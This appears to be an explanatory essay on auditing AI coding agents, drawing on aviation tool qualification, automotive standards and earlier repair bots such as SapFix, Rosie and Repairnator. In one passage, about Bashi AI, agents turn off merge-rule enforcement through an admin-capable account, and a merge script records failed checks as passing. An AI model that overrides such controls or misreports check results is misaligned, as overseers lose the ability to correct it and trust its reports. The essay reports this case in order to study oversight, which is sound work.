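# Auditing AI coding agents: assumptions, outside checks and accountability

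## What it means to audit a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read and edit files and run commands and tests, stopping when it judges the task done. Auditing one means establishing from evidence what it did, what it assumed and whether the result is right, without having to rely on the agent's own report. Programmers have long checked each other's work in a similar way, by reading the code and running automated tests. Agents' work is harder to check because they produce so many changes and can finish one without a person following each step.

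GitHub, the largest host of source code, says agents started over 40% of its pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, says in its stock-market prospectus that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's own code that month. Both companies are reporting on themselves. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define "contribution" and that no third party has verified the internal records behind the figure.

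### One request, from ticket to merge

*Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (Melo, 2026) describes a small repair to a payment service. The example raises most of the problems an auditor faces, but Melo made up the service and its bug to illustrate a research agenda, and no agent ever ran on them.

After a recent change to the service, some refund requests crash with a null-reference error, meaning the program tried to use a missing value. A developer opens the ticket reporting the fault and asks an agent to fix it.

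The agent first reads the ticket, the commit (a saved change) that last altered the refund code, and a failing integration test, which runs several connected parts of the service and compares the result with the expected one. It also reads two house rules. Amounts of money must use a fixed-point `Money` type, because ordinary floating-point numbers cannot hold most decimal fractions exactly, and any code that takes requests from outside must validate its inputs before passing them on.

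The agent then writes a patch that adds a missing validation step. A coding agent normally runs the test next, and if the test still fails, the model receives the error message and the agent edits the code again. This is a feedback loop, in which something checks the result of a change and reports back to the person or program that made it.

The patch comes with an explanation that lists the commit that introduced the bug, the test that now protects the behaviour and the convention the fix follows. It also includes one assumption that the developer must confirm, which is that no part of the system that calls the refund code has a legitimate reason to send an empty payer identifier.

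Melo's sketch ends with the developer accepting, modifying or rejecting the patch. On a working team, the agent would submit the patch as a pull request, which triggers automated checks. Tom's Hardware says these include formatting checks and tests that the new code does not break existing functions. A reviewer reads the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, and approves it or asks for changes. Finally, someone merges the pull request, which adds the new code to the main codebase.

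The agent's choice about the empty payer is an assumption, meaning a choice about required behaviour that the request did not settle. The developer wanted the crash to stop, and the ticket may well contain nothing about what should happen to a refund without a payer. Melo's agent discloses its choice. If it had not, the assumption would have been silent, and the code would look exactly the same.

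To go further than Melo does, suppose that customers can buy without an account and that refunds for those purchases arrive with the payer field empty. The new validation rejects all of these refunds. The crash is gone, and the test also passes unless it includes a guest refund. These customers still cannot get their money back, and the fault is harder to notice because the error log now has fewer errors.

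### Finding the assumption, testing it, tracing the decision

Finding the assumption is easy if the agent wrote it down and someone kept the text. Otherwise the auditor starts from the diff, which shows a line that rejects empty payers but doesn't show that the agent could have done something else, such as looking up the payer from the original purchase. To see that the agent had a choice, the auditor needs the specification (the written account of what the software must do) and preferably the session record (the stored log of the agent's run). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log rejected plans as well as actions. This would help a good deal, because a rejected plan strongly suggests that the request left something open.

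Engineers give agents mixed instructions about such gaps. In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) analysed 91 files of standing rules that engineers at a large technology company had written for a coding agent. The behaviours the engineers wanted included inferring intent from context to resolve ambiguity and asking the user when unsure. An agent that tends to infer rather than ask will presumably make more unstated assumptions.

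To test the assumption, the auditor needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. The auditor could search the codebase for everything that calls the refund code, look through past requests for empty payer fields, ask the team that runs the checkout, or write a test that submits a guest refund. An outside check is one that the agent did not write and cannot alter. The integration test in Melo's example existed before the agent began, but it counts as an outside check only if the agent also lacks permission to edit it.

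*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) extends to agents an old distinction in software engineering between verification, which checks whether a team built the system correctly, and validation, which checks whether it built the right system. Running the ticket's test verifies the refund patch, but validating it requires knowing who buys from this company, which may not be recorded in any code. Aleti and colleagues want developers to be shown evidence that includes assumptions and uncertainty, and to inspect it selectively instead of reading everything an agent produces. That seems right for the refund patch, where one sentence about empty payers is more useful to a reviewer than the full log.

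Tracing the decision means establishing who confirmed the assumption, when, and for which version of the code. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions for an auditor: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Its most useful result for the refund case concerns missing fields. If a field needed to decide a rule appears in none of the log entries that could bear on that rule, the rule evaluates to ⊥, meaning undecidable from the record, rather than to "comply" or "violate".

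A rule might require a developer to confirm every flagged assumption before merge. If the log has no field for confirmation, the auditor cannot tell whether anyone confirmed the assumption about empty payers, even if the log holds thousands of tool calls. Nian and colleagues concede that the result is not deep, but it does mean that before the agent runs, a team has to work out what it will want to ask.

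Auditing a claim about many changes takes more than auditing a claim about one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) counts a claim as auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for deciding the claim. For example, one authenticated counterexample contradicts the claim that a developer confirmed the assumptions in every refund fix that agents merged in October. Supporting that claim requires proof that the log captured every fix, because any missing fixes may be the ones whose assumptions no developer confirmed.

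### Explaining, recording, verifying, answering

People who ask for "transparent" or "accountable" agents often fail to distinguish between explaining the code, recording the agent's actions, verifying the result and taking responsibility for it. Any one of these could be done for the refund patch without the others.

Melo gives a variant in which the patch follows the validation rule and passes the failing test, but silently converts `Money` to floating point. The test verifies only the behavior it covers, and the explanation omits the conversion, which will cause trouble later. A language model can just as easily write a clear paragraph on why empty payers never occur without opening a single file that calls the refund code, and a reader couldn't tell from the paragraph whether it had. A session record would show which files the agent opened, the edit, the test command and the output, but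 it might still contain no reason for rejecting empty payers instead of handling them.

Only people and organisations can answer for the result. Under the usual definition of accountability, from the political scientist Mark Bovens, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can question and judge it, and consequences may follow. Farrag and Saber (2026) apply this definition to coding agents in *Where Accountability Lives*. Nian and colleagues use "accountability" more narrowly, for the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. They call the system property that makes this possible "auditability", and argue that no agent system can be accountable without it.

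That claim is nearly true by definition in their narrow sense, but it looks too strong in Bovens's. A company can compensate the guest customers and discipline an engineer while nobody knows what the agent did or why. Someone has borne the consequences, but not in a way anyone should want. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for that engineer's position as the nearest human, who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Melo warns that developers may end up in this position when an agent spreads a task over more steps than they can realistically inspect.

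A record can also exist without anyone being able to identify the decision behind it. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) describes a case at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is technical lead. From 3 October 2026, a change could enter the company's main codebase only with a passing check and an approval from an account other than the author's. Excluding merges by dependency bots, all 263 merges up to the middle of that month met the rule. In 71 of them, the only approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. Manji had made the decision for some of the approvals from that account and left others to the agent, but neither GitHub nor Manji kept a record of which were which.

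This case involves one small company, studied by the person whose account is in question, but the mechanism is general. GitHub stores an account, a revision, a state and a time. An auditor of the refund patch could read all of these and still not know whether anybody had thought about guests.

Contracts do not close the gap either. Farrag and Saber compared the documentation of four coding agents with their providers' terms. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, but its documentation describes the product doing the evaluating and recording the outcome as an approval. Nothing in the documentation they collected would show whether a user had met that responsibility. Their preprint covers published documents as they stood on particular dates and offers no evidence of what developers do, so how often users fail to meet the responsibility is an open question.

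### Where people stand in relation to the loop

Someone has to be in a position to catch the guest refunds, and teams can arrange this in broadly three ways.

- **Approving every change.** A person reads each pull request before merge and can refuse it. In the refund case the developer checks the assumption before any customer feels the effect. The price is time, and how much reviewers catch at high volume is in dispute. Melo proposes measuring how long developers take to decide, and treating a quick acceptance of a subtly wrong patch as a sign of over-trust.
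- **Supervising a running process.** The agent merges within set limits while a person watches the results and can stop or reverse it. The guest refunds would show up as a rise in rejected requests, after the service had already refused some customers. That may be tolerable for a refund and would not be for deleted data. There is also a risk that the supervisor loses track. Hassan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Software Engineering*, point to research on automation in which higher levels of it moved the risk from failures of execution to failures of supervision.
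- **Qualifying a tool in advance.** People test the tool before use and decide which of its output they may rely on without a full recheck, as the makers of aircraft software do with some of their tools. For the refund agent they would have to establish how it behaves when a request leaves something open, in code it has not met before.

*Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026), written for the consultancy Thoughtworks, distinguishes people in the loop from people on the loop by what they do when they dislike an agent's output. A person in the loop fixes the output, by editing the patch or telling the agent to correct it. A person on the loop changes the harness, meaning the specifications, quality checks and workflow guidance that steer the agent, so that the next patch comes out right. For the refund fault, a developer in the loop would remove the line that rejects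 guests, while a developer on the loop would add a test for guest refunds and a standing instruction for the agent to list every caller before tightening an input check.

Morris prefers the position on the loop, largely because agents generate code faster than people can inspect it. Morris contrasts this with staying outside the loop, where people state what they want and leave the method to the agent. The argument is good as long as agents cannot change the harness. At Bashi AI they could, because they worked through an account that could administer the merge rules. Manji reports that around the end of September the agents switched off enforcement for individual merges. A merge script also recorded failed checks as passing.

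Morris expects teams to go further and let agents recommend changes to their own harness, with some recommendations eventually taking effect automatically. The auditor of the refund patch would then also need the harness's history to find out which checks applied on the day of the merge and which person or agent had last changed them.

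## Compilers and code generators in aircraft software

Programmers have relied on compilers to write code automatically since the 1950s. A compiler translates human-readable source code into the instructions that a processor runs. Hardly anyone reads those instructions, because one line of source can become a dozen of them, and reading them is slow and rarely informative. The language standard defines what the source means, so the compiler's output can be judged correct or incorrect. Thousands of other teams use the same compiler and report its faults. When a team tests its compiled program, it also tests the compiler's work on that program.

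That last reason matters most where lives depend on the software. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that safety-critical aerospace projects typically don't qualify their compiler, because tests of the finished software verify the compiler's output. The forum is a user group of the two bodies that write the industry's software guidance. Under that guidance, engineers may leave a tool's output unchecked only if they first show that they can rely on the tool.

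### When a tool needs qualification

The main guidance document is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. The US regulator, the FAA, accepts it as one way to show that airborne software meets the law, according to its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). DO-178C grades software by the worst effect its failure could have. Cofer (2015), in *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, lists the levels as A for catastrophe, B for serious injuries, C for a significant loss of safety margin, D for annoyance to the crew and E for no effect. Level A software must meet 71 objectives.

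Many of those objectives concern traceability. Zietsman (2026) writes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that at level A, every requirement must trace to code and tests. Every piece of code must also trace back to a requirement, so code without one is a fault even if it works.

This rule would have caught the silent assumption in the refund patch. No requirement in the ticket covers the line that rejects empty payers, so a reviewer would have to find one, write one or delete the line. Aviation engineers use the term "derived requirement" for a requirement that is added during development and does not trace to a higher-level requirement. DO-178C requires developers to send these to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. A derived requirement is much like a disclosed assumption, except that a specific group has to review it.

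A project must qualify a tool when the tool replaces, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. The FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003), written for the previous edition, DO-178B, turns this into three questions:

- Could the tool insert an error into the airborne software, or fail to detect one that is there?
- Will the tool's output go unverified by any other activity?
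- Does the project use the output to meet or replace one of the required objectives?

A project needs to qualify the tool only if all three answers are yes. For a compiler, the first answer is yes and the second is normally no. At level A, engineers must also separately verify any instructions the compiler adds that they cannot trace to the source, so they read some of its output. The tool's complexity and inner workings do not affect the answers.

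### Three criteria and five levels

DO-178C sorts the tools that need qualification by the harm they could do. Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, since these can insert errors. Criterion 3 covers tools that check something and can at worst miss an error. Criterion 2 covers checking tools whose results the project also uses to justify skipping other work, for example when a team drops a set of tests because an analyser found no faults.

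The criterion and the software level together determine a tool qualification level, or TQL. A separate document, DO-330, lists the requirements for each level. Other industries can also adopt it.

| Level | When it applies | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TQL-1 | The tool could insert an error into level A software | All 76 objectives; tests must show that each condition in the tool's own code can change the outcome of its decision |
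| TQL-2 | The tool could insert an error into level B software | Somewhat fewer objectives; tests must take every branch in the tool's code |
| TQL-3 | The tool could insert an error into level C software | Fewer again; tests must run every statement in the tool's code |
| TQL-4 | The tool could insert an error into level D software, or could miss one at level A or B while its result excuses other work | A full description of the tool's functions, and verification that the tool matches it |
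| TQL-5 | Any other tool that could only miss an error | 14 objectives; the user tests the tool from outside |

At TQL-5, the lowest level, the user needs nothing from the tool's maker. From TQL-1 to TQL-4, the maker must show how it developed the tool. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, the maker must also qualify any tools it used to build or check the tool if nobody verified those tools' output.

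The FAA's order justifies the gap by how many failures it takes for an error to reach the aircraft. A checking tool can only miss an error that something else has already introduced, so two processes have to fail, whereas a tool that writes code can introduce an error with a single failure. This reasoning assumes that the two failures are independent. If one agent writes both the code and the tests, a single misreading of the request can produce a wrong function and a test that the function passes.

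Suppose engineers draw the control law for a level A elevator system as a diagram, and a code generator turns the diagram into C. If they review all of the C against the diagram, the generator needs no qualification. If they want to skip that review, the generator falls under criterion 1 and needs TQL-1.

The generator's makers must then write down the rule for translating every kind of block. For the limiter, the rule would state what the C code does at exactly 15 degrees and when the input is not a number. They must verify that the rules are right and test that the generator follows them. The project can then skip most of the source code review (Pothon, 2013, *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*), but it must still measure worst-case running time and stack use on the generated code and confirm that the generator processed every input file.

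Qualification also doesn't check whether the diagram is correct. If the diagram sets a limit of 15 degrees when it should be 10, a TQL-1 generator will reliably produce code with a limit of 15. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial crash on record has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 fit that statement only because the flight-control software did what its requirements called for, which included acting on a single faulty sensor.

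**A test tool.** The same project uses a program that runs the tests and reports pass or fail. It cannot change the elevator code, but it could report a pass for a test that failed, and nobody rechecks its results. That puts it under criterion 3, at TQL-5. The user writes down what the tool must do, perhaps "report a failure if the output differs from the expected value by more than 0.1 degrees, or if there is no output". The user then installs the tool where it will run and tries it on cases with known answers, including some that should fail. The user must also check whether any of the tool's known bugs matter for this project.

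A small change in how a team uses a tool can subject it to stricter requirements. The FAA's order gives the example of a tool that adds measuring code to a program before testing and removes it afterwards. Although people would naturally call this a test tool, it must meet the stricter requirements if the team ships the program as the tool left it, without further checks, because the tool could have altered the product.

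### The car industry's version

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how controllable it is. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, which sets how rigorous and independent the work must be.

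Engineers make two further judgements about each tool. Tool impact is TI1 if they can argue that a malfunction could not introduce or hide an error in a safety-related part, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if they have high confidence that the rest of their process would prevent or catch the tool's errors, TD2 if they have medium confidence, and TD3 if they have less. Together, these two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

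| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A generator that writes code for a brake controller falls in the TI2 row. If engineers test every generated function against its requirement on the real processor, they can claim TD1, which puts the generator at TCL1 with no need for qualification. If they test only the assembled controller, they would catch gross errors but might miss a rounding fault that matters at one speed, so TD2 and TCL2 seem right. If they build the code straight into the product, the result is TD3 and TCL3. For the most dangerous hazards, a tool at TCL2 or TCL3 needs strong evidence. The standard prefers validating the tool itself or showing that its makers developed it under a safety standard, and gives less weight to a good history of use.

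In aviation, the question is whether anyone verifies the output. Here it is a matter of degree, so a team can be too optimistic about its own checks. A team could lower a coding agent's classification to TCL1 by asserting that its reviewers catch the agent's errors, but that assertion isn't worth much unless the team has measured how many errors they catch.

### Proving the compiler, or checking each result

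Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria developed CompCert, a C compiler. It has a computer-checked mathematical proof that when it successfully compiles a program, the compiled code does only what the source allows. The proof covers source programs with no undefined behaviour, which means operations that the C standard leaves without a meaning.

The proof doesn't cover whether the source does what its author wanted, how long the program takes to run, or whether it runs out of memory. It also relies on things it doesn't verify, including the assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into an executable, and the formal descriptions of C and the processor. Early versions of the proof also left out the front end, the part of the compiler that reads the source text.

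Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested this compiler and ordinary ones in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have a single correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers or settings and compared the outputs, since any disagreement means at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for at least one valid program.

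The researchers found errors in CompCert too, but in different places. Some wrong code came from the front end, which had no correctness proof at the time. CompCert also generated instructions containing a number too large for its field, because the formal description of the processor omitted the size limit. In the middle of the compiler, the researchers found none of the errors they had found in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, about six CPU-years of testing had found no wrong code from CompCert's development version.

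Teams could use ordinary compilers despite their faults because they tested the output. CompCert did better because a correct translation could be defined exactly. I think only the first approach, testing the output, carries over to coding agents.

It is cheaper to leave the code generator unqualified and check each output. Cofer suggests qualifying a code verifier at TQL-5 instead of a generator at TQL-1. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) applies the idea to Copilot, a language for writing programs that monitor a running system (unrelated to GitHub's assistant). A verifier checks that the C code generated from a monitor behaves the same way as the monitor's source. The paper cites bug reports that show why this is worth doing, including cases where generated code read outside a buffer or had undefined behaviour.

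Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, studied a similar substitution for tools that prove properties of software. The complicated tool outputs its proof, a small separate program checks it, and only the small program needs qualification.

### A coding agent under the same criteria

Suppose a team asks a coding agent to write level A flight code from English requirements and wants to use the code without checking it. The agent could insert an error, so it falls under criterion 1 and must be qualified to TQL-1.

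**A stated specification** looks like the hardest demand for an agent to meet. The generator's makers could list a translation rule for every block. An agent can be given any request a person might type, and some requests, like the refund ticket, leave the right output undecided. Testers then have nothing definite to test the agent against. A team could narrow the job until the specification is precise, for example by having the agent translate only formal diagrams, but an ordinary code generator would probably do that job better.

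DO-178B allowed only deterministic tools, and a language model can return different code for the same prompt. In its order, the FAA calls the demand for identical output too restrictive and instead considers whether someone can establish that the output is correct, including every variation of it. An agent also fails this test, because there is no specification to check its code against. Making the model's output repeatable would not help much, because the model could repeat a mistake, and a slightly reworded request could still produce different code.

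A project can reuse an earlier qualification without further work only if the tool, its requirements and its operating environment have stayed the same. If the tool changes, the team must analyse the impact and redo the affected checks. Companies that sell access to models often update them, but a team could run a fixed model on its own machines. It would also have to freeze the agent's standing instructions, its tools and any documents it looks up. As part of a framework promoted in a preprint, Zietsman proposes that standing instructions include the conditions under which they expire. Freezing an agent is possible, though it is expensive and means missing later improvements.

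TQL-1 requires the tool's maker to supply its requirements, design and code, each traceable to the next. The software around a model could in principle meet this standard, but the model's weights come from training, and nobody wrote them to satisfy a list of requirements.

Statistical testing, which a defender of agents might propose in place of this paperwork, would require a large sample and could still miss many errors. Levy and Perl propose something similar for AI inside products, where a regulator would set an acceptable failure probability and testers would estimate whether the system stays below it. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one function in 1,000 is wrong, a team needs about 3,000 randomly chosen functions with no errors among them, and a reliable way of knowing that there were none. Even then, a system with 20,000 functions could contain nearly 20 wrong ones. The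 sample must also resemble the next project's requests for the result to apply there.

The defender has a better case if the agent only checks code. A language model that looks for violations of a coding rule, and cannot edit the code, would fall under criterion 3 and TQL-5, where the user needs no evidence about how the maker built it. The stated aim of qualification in DO-178B was to ensure that a tool gives at least as much confidence as the process it replaces. Human reviewers also miss errors, so a team could test whether the model does at least as well by planting errors in code and comparing what each finds, although an authority might not accept that comparison.

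When an agent writes flight code, the practical approach is to verify its output in full. Engineers trace each part of the code to a requirement, review it and run tests based on the requirements, as they would for a colleague's code. Qualified tools can do some of this work, and a proof about the code can replace more of it, provided that people have checked what it proves.

Using a second agent as the checker is a weaker substitute. Pothon notes in *Dissimilar tools* that certification authorities may disagree on whether two separately developed tools can replace one qualified tool. According to DO-330's supporting material, teams should avoid a common cause that could make both tools fail. Two language models may well share such a cause if they were trained on much the same public code.

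### AI aboard the aircraft

Separate rules concern AI that runs during the flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published studies on neural networks and, in 2025, proposed guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation. EUROCAE is writing a standard, ED-324, with a target date of December 2026. According to an EASA study that Zietsman quotes in a survey of this work, DO-178C fits badly because the link between a neural network's requirements and its implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 extends the existing safety standards to AI elements within the vehicle.

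A coding agent runs on the ground and writes ordinary source code, which people can read, test and trace to requirements. That code is compiled in the usual way and installed on the aircraft. The difficulty with neural networks aboard an aircraft is therefore no reason to exempt agent-written code from DO-178C or to ban it. The aviation documents in Zietsman's survey cover AI as part of aviation systems, so a team that wants to use a coding agent has to start from the ordinary rules for tools.

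### A trial at a car-parts supplier

Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, ran an automatic code checker on C++ from ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and other assistants to test whether it complied with MISRA C++, a set of coding rules the industry uses for critical systems. None of the assistants produced compliant code by default.

Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), who work at the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO and at Amazon Web Services, describe an assistant for AUMOVIO's engineers in *Generation and Verification*. The assistant has separate tools to generate code, edit it and verify it against a set of rules. The agent can call the verifier, but developers can also run it themselves on any code, because a check that the agent can skip is not reliable.

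The team collected over 6,000 functions from AUMOVIO's production code, paired where possible with the requirements and diagrams behind them, and held back 822 for evaluation. They tested a model called Qwen3-32B with the rules and context in the prompt, both before and after training it further on AUMOVIO's code. They also tested two other models with prompts alone. Simple pattern-matching checkers then counted rule violations, with AUMOVIO's own code as the human baseline. The table gives the average number of violations per function for four of the six sets of code.

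| Source of the code | C, coding rules | C, architecture rules | C++, coding rules | C++, architecture rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompt only | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, further training on curated code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompt only | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

Every model scored better on C than the engineers whose code is already in production vehicles, but Zinovyeva and colleagues reject the conclusion that the models write better code. A typical rule requires a function to check that a pointer is valid before using it. An engineer may leave the check out because the calling function has already made it, but the checker looks at one function at a time and counts a violation. The models insert checks everywhere and score well, although the extra branches take up memory and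 complicate the timing analysis. The models also had the scoring rules in their prompts.

This shows why a tool needs operational requirements before anyone relies on it. The checker would fail a requirement to report every unsafe pointer and nothing else, and the researchers say that production use needs established checking tools. They did not compile the generated functions, test them or check them against their requirements, so the study gives no evidence that any of them works.

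Nine volunteer developers at AUMOVIO then used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. Four used it daily and four rarely. One said that its code always followed the rules, and five said that it did most of the time. The paper emphasizes that the verifier was the most-used tool, but four developers selected it and three selected each of the other two, and the researchers warn that only large differences are meaningful with nine people. The more useful finding is that developers also ran the verifier on code that people had written.

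Zinovyeva and colleagues want qualified engineers to review everything the assistant produces, the same full verification the aviation rules would require. The pilot study did not record how much generated code the developers committed or how heavily they edited it first, so it cannot show whether the assistant still saves time once time for that review is included.

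## Repair bots whose patches an engineer approves

The full human review that Zinovyeva and colleagues want at AUMOVIO predates language models. In the late 2010s, several teams ran tools that wrote patches automatically for a person to accept or reject. These tools used templates and search instead of a language model, and they could attempt far fewer kinds of change than a coding agent can. They are still relevant here because their makers described what information the person approving a patch had.

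### From a crash to a patch at Facebook

*Program Repair* (2022), a survey of the field, names Facebook's SapFix as the first repair tool that a company deployed end to end. Its makers described it in a 2019 paper. When automated testing made a program crash, SapFix reproduced the crash, which let it tell whether a patch had worked.

SapFix then generated candidate patches for common faults from templates based on past fixes. For example, if a program crashed on a missing value, a template could wrap the offending line in a check that the value exists. SapFix also generated candidates by mutation, which made small changes to the existing code, such as swapping one comparison for another. It ran the tests on the candidates and discarded those that failed, and an engineer decided whether to merge what was left.

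An engineer had to approve the patches because a patch can pass the tests and still be wrong. Researchers call this overfitting, and the refund patch that turned guests away would be an example.

Candidate patches were also often wrong in more obvious ways. Another Facebook tool, Getafix, learned its patterns from fixes people had written. Its top five suggestions included a fix for 526 of 1,268 bugs, so for more than half of the bugs, an engineer could have read all five and found nothing to use.

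### One edit in thousands of places

Google's engineers, by contrast, often knew exactly which edit they wanted, such as replacing an outdated function, but had to make it in thousands of files belonging to hundreds of teams. In *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter of a 2020 book about Google's methods, Wright explains how they did it.

The person making the change first sent a short proposal to a group of about a dozen people who oversaw the process. Once the group agreed, a tool generated the edits and a program called Rosie split them into small changes by code owner. Rosie ran every test that depended on the changed files, then sent each piece to a suitable owner. If the owner didn't respond, Rosie added more reviewers.

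Google requires another engineer to check that any code change does what its author claims, and a code owner to approve it. The pieces of a large-scale change officially went through the same review, but Wright says owners trusted the teams behind these changes too much and often reviewed the changes only cursorily.

Google responded by sending a piece to its owner only if the review needed the owner's knowledge of the surrounding code. The other pieces went to a "global approver", an expert who knew what the edit should look like and how it might fail. The global approver used pattern-matching tools to approve every piece that looked as expected, and read only the exceptions.

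So a person approved the rule behind the edits but very few of the edits themselves. That seems reasonable for changes of this kind, most of which had almost no effect on what the software did. Google's engineers trusted these changes so much that they ignored failures in tests that had recently been unreliable. They would have had much less reason to do so if a language model had written each edit separately.

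Google later used this approach to adapt its software to run on Arm processors as well as the x86 processors it already used. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project took 38,156 commits. Rosie generated 31,984 of them, most of which changed a line or so of configuration.

Code owners refused to migrate 5% of the first 300 or so software packages and 0.6% of roughly the next 600. There were no refusals in the last phase, but this is weak evidence of what the owners thought, because Google used global approval and no longer needed theirs. Google relied instead on a monitoring system that compared each program's behaviour on the two kinds of processor. If a program crashed more on Arm, the system took it off those machines and filed a bug for its owners. Engineers rolled back fewer than 0.8% of one group of applications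 in that phase.

### When a language model writes the edits

Some migrations can't be done by applying one rule. Google's advertising business identified customers and campaigns with 32-bit numbers, which stop at about 2.1 billion, and it needed to move to 64-bit numbers before it ran out. Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, explain the difficulty with a made-up toy shop. One function reads the first bit of a toy's number by shifting the number 31 places. After the migration it must shift 63 places, but the old line still compiles, so a developer who forgets to change it gets no warning.

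The system finds the places where code uses a number and passes the whole file to a version of Google's Gemini model. It throws away the result if the model only changed the spacing, or if the new file doesn't parse, breaks the build or fails a test. It also asks the model whether the change was necessary. A developer then reads the remaining changes, corrects them and sends them to the code's owners.

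Three developers completed 39 of these migrations in a year, with 595 code changes that went to 306 reviewers in 149 teams. The model wrote 214 alone, developers wrote 152 by hand, and developers edited the model's version in the other 229. Developers therefore altered slightly more than half of the changes the model had started, even though its files had already passed the automated checks. Some of those edits may have been trivial. But Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025), in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, report that engineers in the same effort usually had to revert something the model had done because it was incorrect or unnecessary.

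Language models therefore brought back much of the reading that global approval had removed. An expert and then an owner read each change, which slowed the work. In another migration, which moved old tests to a newer testing framework, the model helped convert 5,359 files in three months, and about 87% of the code it generated was committed unchanged. Nikolov and colleagues say that engineers' review speed was the bottleneck, and that they limited the number of changes each week to avoid overwhelming reviewers.

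Neither paper counts the errors that owners caught. The approval records would look the same whether the owners read these changes carefully or skimmed them, as Wright says they did with the earlier ones. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. That statement also leaves unclear how carefully the engineers reviewed the code, and it would be useful to know how long they spent on it.

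### Repairnator's human disguise

Google's reviewers could know that a tool had written the code, but the reviewers in an experiment by a French and Swedish research team did not know. The team's bot, Repairnator, monitored open-source Java projects for changes that failed their automated tests and tried to repair the code before the developers could.

The bot first had to reproduce the failure on its own machines. It then ran several repair algorithms, one of which dealt only with missing values. If an algorithm found a patch, a member of the research team checked that it looked like something a person would write and submitted it to the project as a pull request.

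In its first long run, in 2017, Repairnator found 11,523 test failures in 1,609 projects and produced patches for 15 bugs, according to *How to Design a Program Repair Bot?* (Urli and Seinturier, 2018). *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2018) adds that the bot could reproduce only 3,551 of the failures, about 31%. Monperrus and colleagues judged none of the 15 patches human-competitive, because each either came after the developer's own fix or was of low quality, making the tests pass by coincidence.

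The second run, in the first half of 2018, covered 6,173 failures. The bot drafted 102 patches, according to *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2019). The team proposed 12 of them, and developers merged five. For the other seven, the project's owner either never replied or asked for further changes that the bot couldn't make. The acceptance rate of five in 12 leaves out the 90 drafts that developers never saw.

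The team submitted the patches under the name Luc Esape, a GitHub user with a profile picture who claimed to be a software engineer in their lab. Earlier research had found that developers accept a contribution less readily from a bot than from a person, even when the contributions are identical. The team wanted to know whether the patches were good enough, without prejudice against bots distorting the answer. They later disclosed Luc's identity on each pull request.

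The disguise made the test cleaner, but it also misled volunteers about who they were dealing with. A maintainer who merges a patch from a junior engineer can reasonably expect to ask that engineer about it later. Here the researchers could have explained only what the algorithm had done, since none of them had written the fix.

On 3 May 2018, the bot produced a patch for Ditto, an Eclipse Foundation project. One of Ditto's developers replied that the project could accept pull requests only from users who had signed the foundation's contributor licence agreement. This puzzled the researchers, because a bot can't sign an agreement and probably has no right to. The developers still merged the patch, and one of them thanked "Luc" for going through the Eclipse process, so someone evidently dealt with the agreement, though the 2018 paper does not say who.

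Monperrus and colleagues ask who owns a repair bot's contribution and who is responsible for it: the person running the bot, the person who built it or the designer of the repair algorithm. They leave the question open. The Linux kernel project now partly answers it for its own code by requiring a human to sign such contributions.

### Whether the same conditions hold for a coding agent

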